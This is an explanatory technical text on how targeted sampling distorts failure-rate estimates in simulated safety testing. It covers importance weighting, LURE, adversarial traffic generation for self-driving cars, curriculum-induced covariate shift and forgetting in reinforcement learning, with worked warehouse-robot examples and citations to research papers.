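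## How targeted sampling distorts risk estimates and how to correct them

Suppose the tester in the warehouse example splits the 100 remaining runs evenly between the two least-known kinds of state, the ramp and the dock. If failures occur exactly as often as the true risks imply, the 50 runs on the ramp produce 5 failures and the 50 at the dock produce 15. With the 20 earlier failures at the crossing, the total is 40 failures in 202 runs, or 19.8%, whereas the robot's true failure rate in deployment is 5.2%.

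The separate risk estimates are not at fault. The dock's 15 failures in 50 runs are a fair measure of its risk, because choosing where a run starts doesn't change what happens afterwards. The distortion comes from pooling the runs, since the ramp and the dock account for half of them but only 2% of deployment. To correct it, the tester can multiply each state's observed risk by its share of deployment:

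0.9 × 0/60 + 0.08 × 20/40 + 0.015 × 5/52 + 0.005 × 15/50 = 0.043

The result, 4.3%, is much closer to the truth. We get the same figure if we give each run an importance weight equal to its state's share of deployment divided by that state's share of the runs.

| Starting state | Share of deployment | Share of runs | Weight | Failures | Contribution to overall rate (points) | Largest contribution the runs allow (95%) |
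|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 0 of 60 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Crossing | 8% | 20% | 0.40 | 20 of 40 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Ramp | 1.5% | 26% | 0.058 | 5 of 52 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Dock | 0.5% | 25% | 0.020 | 15 of 50 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The remaining gap of 0.9 points comes almost entirely from the open floor, where a true risk of 1% happened to produce no failures in 60 runs. A single failure there would have raised the estimate by 1.5 points, about five times as much as the 20 failures on the ramp and at the dock together. The weights correct the average, but neither they nor the 100 new runs added information about the floor, which alone could still contribute up to 4.4 points, as it could before those runs.

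In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) make the same argument about classifiers trained on actively chosen examples. Weighting restores the right proportions on average, but the data still contain less detail where the selection took few examples. They conclude that no actively chosen dataset can suit every later use, because every active strategy has to undersample something. In their experiments, one classifier could sometimes learn well from examples chosen for another, depending on the data and the pair of classifiers.

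### Importance sampling and its condition

The correction works for any uneven choice of starting states, as long as the tester knows how uneven it was. Let P(x) be the probability of state x in deployment, f(x) its risk and q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. The overall failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

The second sum is an average over the tester's own choices, with each risk multiplied by the weight W(x) = P(x)/q(x). The tester can therefore estimate p from n runs as

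p̂ = (1/n) · Σ W(xᵢ) cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. This is *importance sampling*. The estimate is unbiased on one condition, that q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) f(x) is. If a state can fail in deployment, the tester must have some chance of picking it.

The 100 new warehouse runs violate this condition because none of them could start on the floor or at the crossing. On their own they would give an overall rate of 0.3%, and repeating the plan a thousand times would make that figure more precise without correcting it. An accurate estimate therefore depends on the older runs.

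Meeting the condition is not enough for a good estimate from few runs. The variance of p̂ is

(1/n) · [Σ P(x)² f(x) / q(x) − p²]

which becomes very large if the tester rarely picks a state that contributes much to the total. Minimising the sum, with the probabilities q(x) adding up to 1, gives the best choice:

q(x) proportional to P(x) · √f(x)

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) derives this rule for tests in which the tester controls the starting state but not the chance events that follow. If the starting state settled the outcome, f would be 0 or 1, the square root would change nothing, and the rule would sample only states that fail. When outcomes are random, the square root gives more runs to states that fail only occasionally than weighting by f would.

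For the true warehouse risks, the rule puts 58% of runs on the open floor, 37% at the crossing, 3% on the ramp and 2% at the dock. About 95% of runs go to the first two, where they are least useful for a risk map. With 100 new runs, the standard error of the overall rate would be 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for random sampling. Random sampling would need 2.3 times as many runs for the same precision. This is a modest difference, given that the tester would have to know the risks in advance to apply the rule exactly.

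### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

Targeted sampling saves much more simulation when failures are rare, but the risks are then harder to learn. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A network trained to predict its falls would need many examples of them, and collecting those would take far more simulation than training the humanoid did.

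They solved this by using earlier versions of the same agent, which had fallen much more often during training. Those falls were already recorded. They used the records to train a network to predict failure from the starting state and a description of the agent, such as how far its training had progressed. The tester can then use the network to predict failures of the finished agent.

This approach only needs the network to predict the relative risk of different starting states correctly. Suppose the true risk is g(x) · h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting state x and h(θ) is how prone agent θ is to failure. If earlier agents fail 1,000 times as often as the agent being tested, they provide failures for learning g 1,000 times as fast. An error in h multiplies every predicted risk by the same factor, which cancels when the tester converts the predictions into sampling probabilities.

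To estimate the failure rate, the tester proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a starting state from the deployment distribution and ask the network for its predicted risk f.
2. Keep the state with probability √f, and otherwise draw another. No simulation takes place until the tester keeps one.
3. Run the agent from that state. If it fails, add 1/√f to a running total.
4. After the last run, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of fresh draws.

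Finding a single failure is simpler, because the tester draws many states, runs the one with the highest predicted risk and repeats. Uesato and colleagues compared this guided search with random testing on five versions of the humanoid and five of a simulated racing car whose tracks varied. In the median case, the guided search needed 198 times fewer runs to find the car's first failure and 3,100 times fewer to find the humanoid's. Random testing of the humanoid would take about 77 hours to find a fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

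Guided sampling saved far fewer runs, proportionally, in measuring the failure rate than in finding a first failure. To come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability, it needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car (a 14-fold reduction) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (a 34-fold reduction). The saving is smaller because measuring the rate requires sampling every kind of failure that contributes much to it, while a search can stop at the first failure. At 320 seconds per run, the 15,000 humanoid runs would still take one machine 56 days.

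The estimates also helped choose between agents. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid had never fallen, so the test could not rank them. Guided sampling quickly found the weak ones, and the version selected with it was more than three times as reliable.

### When the final agent fails in a new way

The predictor can only identify the kinds of failure that earlier agents had. Suppose a software update stops the warehouse robot from recognising reversing forklifts, and the predictor, trained on older versions, estimates the dock's risk at 0.0001 when it is now 0.3. If the predictions for other places are correct, the square-root rule then starts only about one run in 3,000 at the dock. In a test of 100 runs, there is a 97% chance that none starts there.

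Importance sampling remains unbiased, so its estimates are correct on average over all possible tests, but hardly any single test gives the correct rate. Most tests would start no runs at the dock and give an estimate slightly too low. In the rare test that did start a run there, that run would have a weight of 15, so one failure would add 15 percentage points to the estimate.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if a predictor underestimates some risks, the whole estimate will often be too low. They mention that this danger is reduced because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and because the one they used for the humanoid gives higher risks to states unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. The tester uses the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise.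 This at most doubles the number of runs, and it protects against a new failure that is common, but not against a rare one that both kinds of test miss.

Repeating old failures is a weaker alternative. Uesato and colleagues also restarted the humanoid from every starting position that had led to a fall in training. This usually found a new fall in fewer runs than random testing did, but one version of the humanoid had learned to handle all of those positions and still fell from others.

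If the simulator reports how close each run came to failure, the tester does not need weaker agents. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) estimates the probability of a rare failure as a product of larger probabilities. For example, if one run in ten brings the robot within 2 metres of a person, one in ten of those within 1 metre, and one in ten of those ends in contact, the probability of contact is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Each factor is large enough to measure with few runs. The method replaces the sharp limits in this example with distributions that shift gradually towards danger, and uses the results so far to choose each shift. It needs a graded measure of safety, so it would not work with the pass-or-fail results that Uesato and colleagues had.

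Like every method here, it also treats the deployment distribution as known. Sinha and colleagues point out that it can therefore find only failures within the modelled conditions. If the warehouse's managers never told the tester about the dock, no weighting could correct for the omission.

### Correcting a sample drawn from a fixed list

Testers often choose from a fixed list of scenarios and simulate each one at most once. The ordinary weights then give a biased estimate, because a scenario that has already run cannot be drawn again. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derive weights that correct for this, giving the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE. Here "risk" means a model's average error, but the formula also works for a failure rate.

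Suppose the list has N scenarios and the tester simulates M of them. If the scenario chosen at step m had probability q_m of being chosen at that step, its weight is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1 / ((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1]

The estimate is the average of the results, each multiplied by its weight v_m. When the tester chooses the m-th scenario, N − m + 1 are still available, so a scenario chosen with probability 1/(N − m + 1) has a weight of 1. A scenario the tester favoured has a lower weight. If the tester simulates the whole list, every weight is 1 because no correction is needed.

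Suppose a tester has four scenarios, one of which always fails while the other three never do, so the true failure rate is 25%. The tester has two runs and uses a good but imperfect score to choose scenarios. The first pick is the failing scenario with probability 0.7 and each safe one with probability 0.1. If the first pick is safe, the second is the failing scenario with probability 0.8.

| What happens | Probability | Raw failure rate | Weight of the failure | LURE estimate |
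|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing scenario first | 0.70 | 50% | 0.571 | 28.6% |
| Failing scenario second | 0.24 | 50% | 0.417 | 20.8% |
| Both runs safe | 0.06 | 0% | none | 0% |
| Average over all cases | | 47% | | **25%** |

The raw rate averages 47%, nearly double the true rate of 25%. LURE averages exactly 25%, though no single test gives that value. Estimates using ordinary importance weights of 1/(N · q_m) would average about 16%.

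LURE also requires every remaining state to have a nonzero probability of being chosen. Most of the acquisition scores described earlier don't meet this requirement, because the tester always simulates the state with the highest score, leaving every other state with a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into probabilities, or choosing at random a small share of the time and by score otherwise. If some states can never be chosen, the estimate is too low by exactly their contribution to the average.

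The corrected estimate is unbiased, and a good score can also reduce its variance. If each scenario's probability were proportional to its true error, LURE would be exact after any number of runs. In a test with a fixed classifier of handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias and reduced the variance. In a linear regression problem with a poor score, they removed the bias but left the variance high.

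Still, few researchers correct for the bias. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited papers that followed up a well-known study of active learning for images. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither tried to correct it.

### Why the correction may not improve training

A tester can also apply the weights while training a model, much as prioritised replay does with its β correction. Each example's error then counts in proportion to how often such examples occur in deployment, which should produce a better model.

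Correcting for targeted sampling helps when fitting a straight line to curved data. An active sampler picks unusual points, and because a line can't pass close to all the points, the unusual ones pull it away from the common ones. By weighting the points, Farquhar and colleagues obtained a line close to the one they would have fitted to the complete data.

The weights made a neural network with about 80,000 parameters slightly worse at classifying handwritten digits. They had the same effect or none on pictures of clothing, with another kind of network, and with a more balanced set of digits. The researchers attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training error too low. Active sampling picks hard examples, which makes the training error too high. The weights remove only the second bias, so it no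 longer offsets the first. In the researchers' measurements, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign for the digits, while overfitting was negligible for the straight line.

In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested Farquhar and colleagues' explanation with a network that can adjust its own depth and stays simple when data are scarce. It overfitted much less than a standard network, and on some datasets the overfitting was smaller than the bias from active sampling. If the explanation were right, the weights should have improved performance on those datasets. They removed the bias from the error estimates but made no difference to the trained networks' performance.

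Murray and colleagues offer another explanation, based on variance. Weights make a few examples count for much more than others, so the trained model depends more on which examples happened to be sampled. For a flexible network, this extra variance may cancel the benefit of reduced bias. A few points are enough to determine a straight line, so its variance hardly rises. This explanation fits both sets of results, but Murray and colleagues did not test it directly.

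Van Tulder and Loog show how a large weight can make a classifier worse. They built a dataset with two dense clusters surrounded by a thin ring of outliers with the opposite labels. When the active sampler picked one of these outliers, its large weight often distorted the final classifier, and random sampling did better on average. They had to tune the ring's density carefully to produce this effect, so it may be uncommon in practice.

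A later result fits the pattern that simple models gain most from weighting. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a failure predictor by mixing three ready-made ones, so they had to fit only three proportions to the test results. Weighting the results generally made the mixture more accurate.

Using the weights to train a neural-network safety critic is therefore optional, but worth comparing with unweighted training. The case for using them is much clearer in evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights whenever actively chosen data are used to evaluate a finished model, because overfitting no longer matters once training is over.

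### Steering the traffic during a run

Choosing the starting state gives a tester limited control over traffic, where danger usually comes from what other drivers do later. A tester can also steer the surrounding cars, for instance by making one cut in sharply. The results then misstate even the risk of a single starting state, and each run's weight has to account for every action the tester influenced:

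W = [P(u₀ | s₀) / q(u₀ | s₀)] · [P(u₁ | s₁) / q(u₁ | s₁)] · …

Here u is what the surrounding cars do in state s, P is the probability that real drivers would do it, and q is its probability in the test. Small differences between P and q compound over a run. Over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps per second, a ratio of 0.9 at every step gives a weight of about 0.00003, while a ratio of 1.1 gives nearly 14,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate, which gives it high variance. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* cites this variance as a reason importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenarios.

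The solution is to interfere rarely. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) changed a surrounding car's behaviour only at a few critical moments, which they chose using hand-written rules. The surrounding cars otherwise behaved naturally, so nearly every ratio was exactly 1.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set the probability, at each critical moment, that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The training reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, with a larger penalty for crashes with large weights. These crashes make the estimate unstable, so a higher reward means fewer tests are needed for the same precision.

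Ordinary training fails at this because almost every step of every run is uneventful and contributes only noise. Dense reinforcement learning deletes those steps and links the critical ones together, so that a crash at the end of a run affects only the decisions that could have led to it. In a simpler task, where the goal was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 80.5% of the runs and 99.3% of the steps from the training data. The network learned the task, while the same network trained on all the data made no progress.

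On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of the steered runs. In natural traffic it crashed about once in 6 million runs, so the raw rate was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the rates matched those in natural traffic to within the precision of the test, both overall and for each type of crash. The method needed about 91,000 runs to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

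Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two closed tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million. These totals are close to the warehouse's budget but exclude the simulation needed to train the network beforehand.

Training such a network can introduce its own bias. In one version, the network collected its training data by following its own latest decisions. The crash rate rose steadily during training, but the finished test underestimated the true crash rate. A high rate of crashes in a test is therefore no evidence that its weighted estimate is right. Collecting the data with a rule that stayed fixed during training avoided this bias.

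The method also covers only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. Risks from weather, sensor faults or road works would need their own distributions.

### Pairing the crash rate with a coverage test

Some of the same researchers later added a second test alongside the crash rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread test cases across chosen driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and across low, medium and high risk levels within each skill. They left out cases that need almost no reaction and cases where a crash is unavoidable. They wanted to check the whole range of each skill, so how often a case occurs in real traffic doesn't determine how many tests it gets.

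In one cited study, more than 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is one reason to test ordinary situations, as in the open floor example.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The weighted crash rate was 0.003 per mile, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The coverage test revealed differences between skills that the overall rate would not have shown. The system passed 6 of the 14 skills without a collision. It crashed in under 3% of unprotected left turns, but hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk.

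The crash-rate test also found failures nobody had been looking for, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed. The test was slow even with the acceleration. About 3,500 episodes took around 936 hours on several cloud servers, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier account of the project.

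Two assumptions limit how far to trust the rate. First, the method uses a model of human driving, in place of the car under test, to decide which manoeuvres are dangerous. If the car fails in situations people handle easily, the tests will include too few of them. The method of Uesato and colleagues has the same problem when an agent fails in a new way. Second, the method assumes that the simulated traffic is realistic. With human drivers, the simulation gave 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in real records. These figures agree partly because the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crash types matched real statistics.

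Weighting corrects how often crashes count in a risk estimate, but it doesn't account for who was at fault. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, compared each simulated collision with what a careful, competent driver would have done in the same position. Their method was designed to generate avoidable collisions, but the reference driver could have avoided only 88.7% of them in city traffic and 57.5% at roundabouts. The best earlier method reached about half the city figure. Unavoidable crashes still belong in a risk estimate because people get hurt either way, but a raw collision count is a poor measure of how much the driving software could improve.

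### Checking a targeted estimate

A tester who targets runs should decide before starting how many to protect from the targeting. This *coverage floor* is a minimum share ε of runs drawn without regard to the scores. If these runs come from the deployment distribution and the others from a targeted distribution t, the overall sampling probability is

q(x) = ε · P(x) + (1 − ε) · t(x)

Since q(x) is never below ε · P(x), no weight can exceed 1/ε. With a floor of 20%, the largest possible weight is 5, so the dock's weight of 15 in the earlier example could not occur. The tester should record q for every choice, because computing the weights later requires it.

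Yang and colleagues used this formula with several floors to test simulated agents. In a game where three predators chase one prey, they retrained a predictor on the chosen tests and measured how well it identified failures. Its average precision, a score that is 1 for perfect predictions, rose from 0.127 with no floor to 0.145 at 5% and 0.156 at 20%, then fell to 0.149 at 50%. With no floor, the tests stayed in regions that the predictor already handled easily. The differences are small and the experiments used up to 150,000 tests, so these results are only weak guidance for someone with 100 runs.

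The floor also guarantees that every possible failure comes up eventually, but this can take many runs. A 20% floor drawn from deployment would start one run in 1,000 at the dock. For a risk map, it is better to draw the floor evenly over the kinds of state, which would give each kind at least 5 of the 100 runs. For an overall rate, the floor should be drawn from deployment, and 20% may be too little. If the other 80 runs went to the ramp and the dock, the new runs would estimate the warehouse's overall rate about as poorly as 20 random runs, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

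A tester who chooses from recorded situations can aim for both coverage and realistic proportions. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 118 cases from about 56,000 fifteen-second recordings of human driving. Their method first spreads the cases across the range of conditions, including rare ones, and then weights them to resemble the full set. Of the methods they compared, one overemphasised extreme cases and so misrepresented the full set, while several others missed the extremes.

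The second check uses *held-out runs*. The tester draws these from the deployment distribution and doesn't use them to choose states, train the predictor or adjust settings. If the weighted estimate is right, the held-out runs should fail at about the estimated rate.

A small held-out set can catch only large errors. With 30 held-out runs in the warehouse, there is an 80% chance of two failures or fewer. That result would be unlikely if the true rate were the raw 19.8%, so it would show that the raw rate is wrong. But distinguishing 4.3% from 5.2% would take about 2,300 runs. Almost all the held-out runs would also start on the open floor, so they would give no useful information about the dock.

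For that reason, the tester should also report the error for each region. Suppose a safety critic predicts a risk of 0.05 at the dock, where the true risk is 0.3. This mistake changes the predicted overall rate by 0.125 percentage points, which is far too small a change to detect with held-out runs from deployment. But in 50 separate runs from the dock, the tester would see about 15 failures, while the critic would predict two or three.

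A report by region should give each region's number of runs, number of failures, the highest risk consistent with those results, and the assumed share of deployment. Readers can then recalculate the overall rate for their own conditions. In a warehouse where 5% of starts are at the dock instead of 0.5%, with correspondingly fewer on the open floor, the same 202 runs give an overall rate of 5.6% instead of 4.3%.

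## What a learner trained on selected states gets wrong elsewhere

A tester who recorded how often each state came up can reweight a failure rate afterwards, but a policy is harder to correct because the uneven data have already shaped its actions, including in states that nobody selected.

### When selection changes the best action

Suppose there is a blind corner on the way to the warehouse's dock. In deployment, a forklift stands behind the corner 10% of the time, and the robot cannot see the forklift as it approaches. Creeping round the corner adds 3 seconds. Driving round at normal speed adds no time if the way is clear, but adds 20 seconds for an emergency stop and restart if it is not. Driving at normal speed therefore adds 2 seconds on average and is the better choice.

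Suppose the tester wants to learn more about forklifts and puts one behind the corner in half of the training runs. Driving normally loses the robot 10 seconds on average in those runs, so it learns to creep every time and will keep creeping in the real warehouse. Creeping becomes the better choice in training once forklifts appear in more than 15% of the runs.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. A curriculum is any rule that adapts which situations the agent trains on, and covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use.

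The same selection would do no harm if a mirror showed the robot what was behind the corner. It would learn to creep when it saw a forklift and to drive normally otherwise, which is right however often forklifts appear. In general, let θ be the hidden condition and τ everything the agent has observed and done so far. The best action depends on how likely each value of θ is, given τ:

P(θ | τ) is proportional to P(θ) · P(τ | θ)

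A curriculum changes P(θ), the rate at which the condition occurs, but not P(τ | θ). If the agent's observations identify θ, that value has probability 1 given those observations, however rarely the curriculum includes it, as long as it is included sometimes. If the observations leave θ uncertain, the altered rate can change the best action.

Extra forklifts behind the corner mislead the robot in this way, but extra runs from the dock do not, because the robot can detect when it is at the dock. A safety critic that works from the robot's sensors has the same weakness. After training on these runs, it would estimate the chance of an emergency stop at 50% instead of 10%.

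### A choice between two fruits

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small game. The agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last one. Only one of the fruits gives a reward in each level, and the agent cannot tell which. The apple gives a reward of 3 in 70% of levels, and the banana gives 10 in the other 30%. Always eating the apple averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 per level, and always eating the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The agent should therefore eat the banana, although it is usually the wrong fruit.

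The apple becomes the better choice if it is right in more than 10/13 (77%) of the levels, so a curriculum needs to raise that share by only 7 percentage points to teach the wrong choice. Choosing levels by regret shifts the share because an agent that always eats the banana has regret only on levels where the apple is right, and the curriculum selects more of those. Once the agent switches to the apple, it has regret only on levels where the banana is right.

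The experiment used the version of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) that trains only on replayed levels. The share of apple levels swung widely during training, and after 200 million steps the agent had still not learned to eat the banana consistently. It did worse than an agent trained on random levels, whose average return plateaued at about 1.0.

The researchers solved the problem by having the program draw the right fruit at its true rate, while the curriculum still chose the number of rooms. The agent trained this way learned to eat the banana whenever it finished a level, and it solved levels with more rooms than the others did. The change helped less when the researchers moved the true odds further from 77%, because the curriculum then had to distort the odds more to reverse the best choice.

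### Black ice

Drawing a hidden condition at its true rate gives up some of the advantage of a curriculum, because the agent gets little practice with rare conditions. Jiang and colleagues examined this in a simulated car-racing task where the agent cannot see black ice. The car can neither accelerate nor brake on the ice. On average, about 6% of a training track's sections were icy, though most tracks had little or no ice.

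They trained each method ten times for 5 million steps and tested the cars on Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. Higher returns mean the car covered more of the track and drove faster. SAMPLR, in the last column, is the researchers' own method.

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | PLR | PLR, ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | **618** | 616 |
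| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | **393** |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | **195** |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | **−1** |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | **−111** |

Under realistic conditions, SAMPLR and PLR with ice at its true rate did equally well. Ordinary PLR scored 75 points less than PLR with ice at its true rate, a gap of more than three standard errors. It also scored 38 points less than random levels, but that gap is only slightly larger than its standard error and could be chance. At 40% ice, SAMPLR scored about twice as high as the next best method, so practice on icy tracks helped in rare conditions without making the car worse in common ones.

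Ordinary PLR gave its agent less ice than random selection did, although a curriculum that looks for difficult levels might be expected to select too much ice and produce a timid driver. Regret is a difference in returns, and a car can get far higher returns on a dry track, so its regret can also be larger there. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is why PLR favoured dry tracks. An agent trained this way is more likely to be over-confident than over-cautious. A tester therefore can't predict the direction of the error from what the score is meant to find, and should count how often each hidden condition came up in training.

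### How SAMPLR corrects the updates

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the curriculum select unusually icy tracks but trains the agent on outcomes that match the true amount of ice. It uses a second copy of the simulator during training.

1. The program works out how likely ice is on the sections ahead, given the true rates and the ice the car has met so far.
2. It copies the car's exact position and motion into the second simulator and redraws the ice on all unvisited sections at that probability.
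3. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator computes the reward and the next state.
4. The agent learns from this substituted result, while the original simulator continues the run on the track that the curriculum chose.

The program does the first step with a Beta distribution, like the one for the warehouse's risks. The parameters start at 1 and 15, and the program adds the number of icy sections passed to the first and the number of dry ones to the second. If the car has passed ten sections and four were icy, the expected share of ice ahead is 5/26, or 19%. If all ten were dry, it is 1/26, or 4%. The agent therefore gets plenty of experience driving after meeting ice, but still learns the usual 6% chance of ice for the start of a track.

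In the fruit game, the hidden condition affects only the final reward, so SAMPLR amounts to drawing the fruit at its true rate. The full SAMPLR method is worthwhile when a hidden condition changes what happens during the run.

SAMPLR requires a simulator that can reset to an exact state and a tester who knows the true rates. The racing test met both requirements because the second simulator was an exact copy and the program had access to the distribution that generated the ice. In the warehouse, someone would have to measure how often forklifts stand behind the corner, and any error in that figure would carry over into the robot's behaviour. Running two simulators would also roughly double the computation for each training run, which matters if a run already takes 320 seconds.

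### Crashes that no policy could avoid

Training on hopeless situations can also make a policy too cautious. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in programs that generate dangerous traffic to train self-driving cars. If the other car is certain to hit the learner, every action earns about the same large penalty, so the learner gets no information about which action is better. It may respond by driving too conservatively in general, which makes it worse in normal traffic.

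Their solution is to train the generator to prefer scenarios in which a rule-based expert driver can avoid the crash. This cut the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The remaining scenarios were just as tight, averaging 0.58 seconds to collision at the closest moment both before and after. Policies trained with the full method had fewer collisions and completed more of their routes than the baselines, in both normal and dangerous traffic. The full method also chose scenarios by predicting where the current policy would fail, so removing unsolvable scenarios does not account for all of the gain.

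Restarting from past failures can have a similar but milder effect. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), some episodes began in the same state as an earlier episode that had ended badly. The agent moved more cautiously as a result, but its average reward did not improve.

### Forgetting states that runs no longer visit

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update for one state can change its predictions for others. With a table of counts, the warehouse's estimate for the dock stays the same however many runs start on the ramp. Uncertainty sampling stops choosing a state once the estimate there is good, which can make a network more likely to forget what it learned about that state. The members of an ensemble may then develop the same errors, in which case their disagreement would not reveal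 the lost accuracy.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a cycle in which an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe and so stops collecting examples of it. The old examples drop out of the agent's memory, or become a tiny share of it if the memory keeps everything. The network's estimates then drift until the agent tries the dangerous action again.

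A separate network, the *fear model*, interrupts the cycle by predicting whether a catastrophe is only a few steps away. It keeps its own permanent stores of dangerous and safe states, and each training batch is drawn equally from the two. The method then reduces the agent's learning target in proportion to the predicted danger. The agent avoided catastrophes indefinitely on simple test problems and scored higher on several Atari games.

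The fear model's output can be used as a penalty but not as a risk estimate. Suppose 1% of the states a robot visits are dangerous. Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states multiplies the predicted odds of danger by 99, so the model would predict about 92% for a state whose true chance of being dangerous is 10%.

*Trial without Error* (2017) gives direct evidence that continued training can cause forgetting. An overseer blocked an agent's catastrophic actions in the video game Pong, and the researchers counted how often the agent attempted them. In a related test without blocking, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten after the agent had mastered the game. The catastrophe rate fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which stops the network from changing.

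Curricula that move steadily towards harder tasks can have the same effect. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), success on puzzles with few boxes gradually fell as training moved to puzzles with more boxes.

An average can hide such losses. If retraining cut the warehouse robot's risk at the crossing from 0.5 to 0.2 but doubled its risk at the dock from 0.3 to 0.6, the overall failure rate would still fall by more than 2 percentage points. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, therefore measure forgetting separately for each problem. Their *unrecovered loss* is the best success rate so far minus the current one, averaged over problems:

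net improvement = gain to the best level reached − unrecovered loss

Shen and colleagues applied this to language models learning to solve reasoning problems by trial and error. The set of problems was fixed, but the model's current ability determined which problems gave mixed results and so provided a learning signal. To isolate the effect of this shifting selection, they saved the successful answers from this training and used them to train fresh copies of the model, one on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled.

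On mathematics problems, one model trained in the original order gained 15.6 percentage points and lost 7.9 that it did not recover. In the shuffled order it gained 14.0 and lost 3.6, so it ended up more accurate. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject, and lower final accuracy in four of them. Since both copies trained on the same answers, the difference came from the order alone.

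### Losing the ability to learn

Retraining a network on the old states can often undo forgetting. A network that has become worse at learning from any data has a more serious problem. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this problem in agents trained for 2 billion steps on generated physics tasks.

With PLR on the most complex tasks, the network's weights kept growing, its internal features became more alike, and its predictions became worse at ranking situations by the returns that followed. PLR continued to prioritize levels with low learnability (the success rate times the failure rate). PLR's scores depend on the network's own predictions, so a deteriorating network can also distort the choice of what to train on next.

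Two changes to the learner, used together, raised success rates and returns with PLR and two other ways of choosing levels, without any extra simulation. One limits the size of the weights, and the other has the network predict a distribution over ranges of value instead of a single number. On the hardest tasks, limiting the weights produced most of the benefit. When training on the simplest tasks continued to 5 billion steps, the ordinary agent's return declined while the modified agent's kept rising.

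The changes also helped agents trained on random levels, so the problem is not specific to targeted selection. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not establish what causes the decline. In one test, training moved from small tasks to medium ones and back. The ordinary agent lost much of what it had gained on medium tasks, and the modified agent kept more of it, but they caution that the test does not show whether the modified agent forgot less or was better able to learn.

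### Mixing in ordinary states

The most common remedy for forgetting is to keep ordinary states in the training data. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) reports that retraining a model only on selected failures can worsen its performance on the original data, and that including a moderate share of original data gave the best compromise. *AdaCuRL* (2025) adds each harder group of problems to the earlier groups instead of replacing them. RARE similarly limits its weight for starting states to keep the original starts in use.

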